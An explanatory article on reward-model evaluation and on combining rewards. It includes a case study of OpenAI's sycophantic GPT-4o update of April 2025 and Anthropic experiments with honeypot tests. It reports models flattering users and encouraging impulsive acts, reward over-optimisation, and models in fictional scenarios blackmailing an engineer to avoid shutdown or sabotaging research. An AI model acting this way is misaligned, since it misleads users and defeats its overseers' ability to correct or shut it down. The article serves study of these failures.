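*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

They then used the reward models in two ways. For best-of-n sampling, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the scores of the answers they picked. For reinforcement learning, they used a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the same language model in 17 separate runs, each with a different reward model. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before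 this training. The table shows four of the 17 runs.

| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also picked the best answers, but training on it improved the language model by less than half a point, compared with six points for a reward model that scored 49.8.

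Across all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark score and the result of PPO. Without the three reward models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark identified terrible reward models but did not help in choosing among plausible ones.

The negative correlation comes from five reward models that did not match the training set-up. Three started from Llama instead of Tulu, and two were trained only on comparisons from a different set of prompts. Apart from the deliberately bad models, these five produced the worst results. Among the nine that did match, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. Each result comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so selection may explain some of these small gaps. Malik and colleagues advise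 developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

The original RewardBench had the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, scores on that benchmark correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

### Reward variance

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write. They measure this with reward variance, the average of

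(score − mean score for the prompt)²

over answers sampled from the language model. Suppose three answers, from worst to best, get scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is perfect, but the variance is tiny. Scores of 0, 1 and 0.9 put the best two answers in the wrong order, but their variance is about 3,000 times as large, so training would quickly move the model away from the worst answer.

The theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training, so it is ten times longer if V is a thousand times smaller. The result also applies to gains in the true reward. It assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

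To test the idea, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for the language model Pythia-2.8B. They varied the share of comparisons that used Pythia's own answers, and took the rest from a public dataset. A separate reward model supplied the "true" reward. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. They put all six on a common scale, because multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance without adding information.

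| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on public answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on public answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had designed one of them to be accurate but slow to train with.

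In the first few passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained, so a developer has to measure reward variance on answers from its own language model.

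### Which errors matter

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Accuracy was again a poor guide to the gain in true reward. However they calculated accuracy, its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They explain this with a simplified model of training, in which each answer has a number that determines its probability. That number changes at the rate

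probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

Errors on answers the model almost never writes therefore have little effect. It also usually doesn't matter exactly how far below average a bad answer scores, because its probability falls anyway.

Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1% and a score of 1, a mediocre answer has a probability of 30% and a score of 0.8, and all other answers score −1. The average score is −0.44, so the best answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Training can stay stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer would become more likely.

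Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error when all the worse answers score below the language model's current average. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. In one experiment, prompts set two constraints, and the reward gave half a point for meeting each. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could then teach the model to meet both, although partial credit worked better in some other cases.

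Accuracy does predict results in some settings. In simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between reward model accuracy and the performance of robots trained on those models. It measured accuracy by how large the scoring errors were, not by how often the scores put responses in the right order. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

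On this evidence, a developer should use benchmarks only to discard poor reward models, and can then try the rest in short training runs and compare the results on a held-out test. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) offers a check that needs no training. The developer samples answers from the starting model and scores each one with both the candidate reward model and a trusted judge. Each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the candidate's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weighted average of the judge's scores is the score that ideal training on that reward would achieve. Real training may fall short of the ideal, as PPO and two other training methods did by a wide margin in the paper's experiments.

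### Adding rewards with different scales

Developers often train on several rewards at once, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. They usually combine the rewards in a weighted sum, which has the same scale problem as averaging benchmark scores.

Reward models make this problem worse. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model's scores for each prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Separately trained models may also spread their scores more or less widely. Malik and colleagues thought scores from different reward models couldn't be meaningfully compared, and used ranks instead. Even with a perfect fit, a large difference in scores shows that people consistently preferred one answer, not that the difference between the answers was important. For example, people may agree almost unanimously that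 a spelling mistake makes an answer worse, even if the mistake matters little.

In an invented example, response P scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response Q scores 2 and 3. The table shows how the winner can change depending on whether the developer combines the scores by average, product or minimum, and when the safety model's scores change but keep their order.

| Safety scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
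|---|---|---|---|
| Original | P, 3 to 2.5 | Q, 6 to 5 | Q, 2 to 1 |
| Multiplied by 3 | Q, 5.5 to 4 | Q, 18 to 15 | P, 3 to 2 |
| Raised by 4 | P, 5 to 4.5 | P, 25 to 14 | P, 5 to 2 |

Adding a constant to one reward model's scores does not change which model has the highest average score, but rescaling those scores can. With the product, rescaling by a positive factor does not change the winner, but adding a constant can. With the minimum, either change can alter the winner.

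### What has to be comparable

Using scores instead of rankings does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Suppose each metric's scale and zero point are arbitrary, so that multiplying one metric's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must not change the overall ranking. Then no rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions when there are three or more candidates and a finite number of metrics.

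Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the order of two responses depends only on their own scores. But multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant can turn 5 and 2 into 100 and 99, or into any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that has to treat all these pairs alike can use only their order, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Scores can be summed across metrics if their differences are comparable, which means that all the metrics share a unit even if each has its own constant. The constants don't affect the ranking because they add the same amount to every response's total. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, under this assumption, the plain sum is the only rule that meets four further conditions: it ranks the responses for every possible set of scores, satisfies IIA, treats all metrics alike, and places a response above any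 that it Pareto-dominates while tying responses whose scores are equal on every metric. Weighted sums also qualify if the metrics need not count equally.

Multiplying scores suits metrics that each have a meaningful zero but their own unit, such as seconds and bytes, because changing a unit doesn't change the ranking. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and each change of unit into an added constant, which cancels when two responses are compared. In 1997 Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark studied rankings of such metrics that meet three conditions. The order of two responses depends only on their scores, a response that is better on every metric ranks higher, and the ranking doesn't change abruptly when scores change slightly. They proved that if all scores are positive, the only possible rule is a product of the scores, each raised to a fixed power. If scores can also be negative,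 a single metric must determine the ranking.

The minimum needs scores with comparable levels, because calling a safety score lower than a helpfulness score has to make sense. Raw Bradley–Terry scores from separately trained models don't meet any of these rules' requirements. They have no meaningful zero, which rules out the product and the minimum, and they may not share a unit, which would rule out the sum.

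Roberts (2006) shows that even when both differences and levels of well-being are comparable, the available rules must leave out some questions about how well-being is distributed.

### Making rewards comparable

One way to supply a meaningful zero is to compare every response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts the reference response's score and then applies

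log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))).

This is the logarithm of the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that people prefer the response to the reference, so adding the transformed rewards is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If the scores of P and Q above were leads over a reference response, P's probabilities would be 99% and 73%, with a product of 0.73, and Q's would be 88% and 95%, with a product of 0.84. Q scores higher even though P has the higher average, because P's helpfulness is already so far above the reference that further gains barely raise the probability. The method needs accurate probabilities from the reward models, and a different reference could change the result.

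Another way is to scale each reward by the spread of its scores in a group of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them before this step. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that the reward with the largest variance can then dominate, whatever weights the developer intended.

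*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Suppose one of two answers fails both of two yes-or-no tests. Adding the rewards before normalising gives the answers scores of −0.71 and 0.71, whether the other answer passes one test or both. Normalising first gives −1.41 and 1.41 when it passes both, a signal twice as strong.

Separate normalisation removes arbitrary constants and scales, so by Sen's result it must break one of Arrow's conditions, and it breaks IIA. Suppose P and Q are grouped with a third answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −5 for safety. The third answer widens the spread of safety scores, so Q's lead in safety counts for less and P ranks above Q. If the third answer instead scores −5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, Q ranks above P. Normalising can also amplify noise. If all the answers are about equally safe, dividing by the tiny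 spread in their safety scores gives noise in those scores as much influence as real differences in helpfulness.

### Mean, minimum and penalised ensembles

Helpfulness and safety are different qualities, so combining them requires a judgement about their relative importance. An ensemble is a group of reward models that all estimate the same quality, and its purpose is to reduce error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

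mean − λ × variance.

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. In this invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5, each rule picks a different response.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 6, 3, 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| T | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| U | 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | **2.25** |

Taking the mean favours a poor response if the score of 6 is a mistake, while taking the minimum rejects a good one if the score of 0 is the mistake. The penalised mean is a compromise, but its ranking depends on the scale of the scores. Tripling every score triples the mean but multiplies the variance by nine, and T then beats U by 6 to 5.25. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this.

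Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and built ensembles of five smaller ones that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to 75% when a quarter of the training labels were reversed. With these noisy labels, using the mean of the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum or the penalised mean did not. With PPO, those two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

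Ensembles did less well on people's actual comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also used five reward models per ensemble. Some ensembles varied only the fine-tuning seed, while others also varied the seed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In a summarising task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model rated the chosen summaries higher than the starting model's in 85.3% of cases when they were chosen using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% using one with different pretraining seeds.

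The choice between mean, median and penalised mean made little difference in these experiments. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was worse overall. The arbitrary constants would have made the minimum and median meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the reward models' training that pulled the two scores in each comparison towards a total of zero.

### Errors that every reward model shares

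No way of combining the scores helps if all the reward models make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

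Models from different developers can share weaknesses too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the averaged reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's mean error is

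v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

When the errors of five reward models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent models would. Adding more models with the same correlation can't do better than two independent ones. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then favors answers that the average overrates. If the averaged score's error has variance v and is no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the highest score among K answers overstates quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any error shared by all answers to the prompt. For five reward models, a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero triples v, which raises this limit by about 73%.

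Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for ideal training with bounded rewards. If the reward models are trained independently by the same process, a larger ensemble brings the outcome closer to that of training on the process's average reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models. The ensemble therefore approaches the best possible outcome if the average reward equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, adding models only reproduces that bias more reliably.

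To detect an error that all the reward models share, a developer needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. If every reward model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, so low disagreement is not evidence that an ensemble is right.

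A single stronger judge is not enough for this, because its random errors look like errors shared by the ensemble. If it underrates an answer by chance, every reward model will seem to overrate that answer. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as a program that checks the final answer and a judge from outside the ensemble. If the reward models seem wrong by both measures, the error is more likely to be theirs. For qualities such as tone, which no program can check exactly, a developer would need human ratings that were not used to train the reward models.

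## OpenAI's release of a sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear instead of what was accurate or helpful. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. Most of the company's metrics had favoured the update, but some expert testers had doubts about it.

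### The evidence before release

On 2 May the company explained its decision in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes four kinds of evaluation.

| Evaluation | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
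| Expert testing | Experienced staff's impressions from using the model ("vibe checks") | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B tests | A small group of users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

A bad result on the safety tests could block a launch, but neither those tests nor any others in the release process covered sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

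OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the testers' concerns. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

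### HH and GG

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that engineers had created many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. The engineers kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and tried those on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

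The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a vague feeling that the tone is off is a weaker reason to delay a launch than a named fault that the company's own rules prohibit.

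The rollback was also a choice between conflicting metrics. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was sycophantic too, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Most users got GG again, and OpenAI did not introduce a less sycophantic default, GPT-5, until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update, HH, was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Experts also disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises.

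A/B tests are bad at detecting this kind of harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to affect an average rating even if the new model made all of them worse.

### The thumbs-up reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

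In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just described a business plan has an interest in hearing that it is good. Lambert also suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and then over-optimised it, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

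Some people openly like sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the online discussions it analysed. People who discuss sycophancy have at least noticed it, so this figure is weak evidence about users who give a thumbs-up to sycophantic responses without noticing the sycophancy.

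*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traces OpenAI's reliance on users' preferences back to the original GPT-4o of 2024. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. It reports that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on science or reasoning but did far better than expected on Chatbot Arena. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

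The A/B tests are limited as evidence for the April update because they counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such tests whether or not its answers are better, so the A/B tests were not a held-out test of quality.

### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

OpenAI tested many of its changes separately before combining them, and each of the main ones had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how such changes can still fail together. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, and the main reward scores the candid answer 6 points higher. Under ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the probability of a flattering answer becomes

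1 / (1 + exp(lead / λ)),

where the lead is the candid answer's advantage in total reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, here 1. The developer is considering two new rewards, each of which favours the flattering answer by 3 points. It rejects any version that flatters users more than 10% of the time.

| Version | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6 | 0.2% | Pass |
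| With a thumbs-up reward | 3 | 4.7% | Pass |
| With a reward for warmth | 3 | 4.7% | Pass |
| With both | 0 | 50% | Fail |

The two rewards together give a figure of 50%, though each alone adds about 4.5 percentage points. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, because the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. A developer who added the two separate effects would expect about 9% and approve the combination.

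The example has only one metric, which ranks all four versions consistently, so it is not a voting paradox and a different voting rule would not help. The developer has to test the combined version. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 tests, but testing the full combination and then retesting it with each change removed in turn takes 11.

OpenAI evaluated the combined update before launch, so a sycophancy test at that stage could have caught the problem even if nobody had foreseen how the changes would interact. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

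### What May's theorem says about the choice

Whatever happened at earlier stages, the final choice was between two candidates, the update and the existing model. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to two candidates, and they can't form a majority cycle. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that with two candidates majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. For models and metrics, they are:

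- Decisiveness: every possible set of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: all metrics count equally, so it doesn't matter which metric cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both models alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if a metric shifts towards a model that is winning or tied, that model wins.

Hansen (2009) sets out the proof in slides with the same title as May's paper. By anonymity, only the number of votes for each model matters. Suppose the votes are equal and the rule picks the new model. Reversing every vote leaves the totals unchanged, so the rule must still pick the new model, but neutrality requires it to pick the old one. Equal votes must therefore give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for the new model breaks the tie in its favour, and further votes keep it ahead. The same argument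 works for the old model.

May's theorem does not apply to the earlier choice among a handful of versions. Hansen quotes Arrow's observation that with more than two candidates, other rules also meet May's conditions, including the Borda count and choosing the candidate with the most first-place rankings.

The offline tests and A/B tests favoured the update, and the expert testers opposed it. If the safety tests favoured neither model, majority rule would have approved the update by two votes to one. OpenAI did not literally count votes, but it did release the update. Lambert estimates that the company checked something like hundreds of signals before release, and if each had one vote, the testers' objection would have had almost no effect on the result.

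The majority was wrong because no metric measured sycophancy and because majority rule gave the testers' warning no more weight than a routine gain. Neither problem involves a cycle. Anonymity, the requirement that all votes count equally, is a way of being fair to citizens, but metrics have no interests to protect, so OpenAI had no reason to insist on it.

Another argument for majority rule treats votes as evidence, like the statistical argument for the Kemeny ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that under the same assumptions a majority is more reliable than any one voter. For example, if three independent metrics are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But when voters are each right less than half the time, the majority is less reliable than any one of them. If users' approval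 is a misleading guide to sycophancy, and three independent measures of approval are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

### Four rules for the same decision

To compare other rules, suppose all the metrics used the same scale. In this invented example, the update gains 1 point on the offline tests and 2 on the A/B tests, but loses 1.5 with the expert testers. Suppose also that a sycophancy test, if there had been one, would have shown a 5-point loss and put the update below the acceptable minimum.

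| Rule | Without a sycophancy test | With a sycophancy test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Release | Tie, 2 to 2 | Ignores how serious a loss is |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Release, +1.5 | Keep old model, −3.5 | Large gains can outweigh a serious fault |
| Minimum standard on each metric | Release | Keep old model | Covers only known faults, and noise can fail good models |
| Veto for any serious flag | Depends on whether the testers' doubts count as serious | Keep old model | False alarms |

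Adding the missing metric would not have been enough under majority rule, because it would only have produced a tie.

A weighted sum takes the size of the loss into account. Without a sycophancy test, the testers' feeling that something was slightly off would have needed more than twice the weight of the other metrics to stop the release, which is a lot for such a vague concern. With the test, the sum favors rejecting the update. But if the gain on the A/B tests had been 8 points instead of 2, the total would have been +2.5, which favors release. This is especially risky with sycophancy, because flattery can raise the A/B results while it lowers the sycophancy score.

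A minimum standard prevents that trade. OpenAI's safety tests already worked this way, but the update passed because they tested for harms other than sycophancy. Adding more tests with minimum standards makes a good model more likely to be rejected by chance. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Reducing the chance to 0.25% per test lowers the total to about 5%, but more bad models will pass unless the tests are also made larger.

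The developer also has to decide whether to compare each update with the previous model or with a fixed limit. If each update may be up to 2 points worse than the last, five updates could make the model 10 points worse, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A fixed limit prevents this drift, but the model already in use may not meet it. A strict limit on sycophancy might well have rejected GG along with HH.

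A veto can block a model for a fault that no test measures, if somebody notices the fault. Whether a veto would have blocked HH depends on which account of the testing is right. A complaint that the tone felt slightly off might not have counted as serious, but a warning from Model Behavior that the model was sycophantic should have.

Giving testers a veto would also block some good updates. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers flag 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. A veto would then stop 4 faulty updates and 19 good ones. The veto is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one faulty release outweighs the loss of about five good updates. Staff may also become reluctant to raise doubts if every flag blocks a launch.

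The developer would lose fewer good updates if a flag only delayed the launch while it tested for the suspected fault. If that test caught 90% of faulty updates and wrongly failed 10% of good ones, the developer would lose only about 2 good updates per 100 and would still stop 3 or 4 of the 5 faulty ones. OpenAI would not have had to develop such a test from scratch, because its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

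Vetoes and minimum standards for new models both favour the existing model, so they violate May's neutrality condition. The *Social Choice Theory* entry compares this kind of bias to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. The bias is reasonable when the existing model's faults are better known and mistakes with a new one could affect hundreds of millions of people. It is harder to defend when the existing model has the same fault, as GG did.

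### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its account of 2 May, it also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to value expert testing more, try some updates on volunteers first and describe known limitations when announcing updates. On paper, OpenAI had added the missing measure of sycophancy and moved towards requiring models to meet minimum standards regardless of their A/B results.

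At first outsiders had little way to check OpenAI's fixes. By late July, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the company had published no technical details of them and had not arranged independent verification.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, provided firmer evidence. On a test where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

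OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, which may make the improvement on the offline test look larger than it is, for the same reason that training on thumbs-up ratings weakened the A/B tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against visible sycophancy may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, though it accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement in the short term. The A/B result is better evidence because it comes from real conversations, but a scorer that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too.

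In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets of tests, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI had been studying emotional reliance when it launched the GPT-4o update in April, but was not yet testing for it.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October it announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for those who wanted that (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI later decided to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and some users again objected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

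OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. But in December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave reaching the top of Chatbot Arena as an example of the goal. Executives also released GPT-5.2 even though some employees objected that they needed more time to improve it. Those employees were not necessarily worried about the model's behaviour, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI had reversed the adjustment.

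OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but it is unclear whether a bad score or a tester's objection would stop a launch that users' ratings favoured. Internal records could settle that. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that demands, among other things, its records on sycophancy.

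## Using alignment tests to choose among training methods

OpenAI released its sycophantic update partly because it had no test for sycophancy. A developer that has a test for a fault can train on cases like those in the test, or keep the test out of training and use it to choose among models. Experiments at Anthropic show that training on such cases can make the test unreliable without fixing the fault.

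### Training on traps and training on advice

Models from several companies have done seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test used three honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

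The researchers first trained the model on situations much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar honeypots, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15%. They then had the model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to be honest and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and training on almost three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

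Another dataset contained conversations in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas. In one, an engineer who protects a power grid asks how much automated defences should do without human approval. The model only gives advice here, whereas in the honeypots it has to act. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

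The researchers also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% | Baseline |
| Honeypots, plain responses | 30 million | 15% | – |
| Honeypots, better reasoning | 29 million | 3% | Little or no improvement |
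| Honeypots, better reasoning | 85 million | 1% | Little or no improvement |
| Advice | 3 million | 1% | Best result |

The honeypot test doesn't distinguish the advice dataset from the larger honeypot dataset, but the advice dataset does better on the audit and is 28 times smaller. It therefore Pareto-dominates the larger honeypot dataset and is the better choice under any sensible selection rule.

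Without the advice dataset, the choice would be harder. The honeypot test would select the model trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the audit would barely distinguish that model from the original. But Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends) harder to detect without reducing it much. Neither score measures how much harder detection becomes, so no rule for combining the scores can take it into account.

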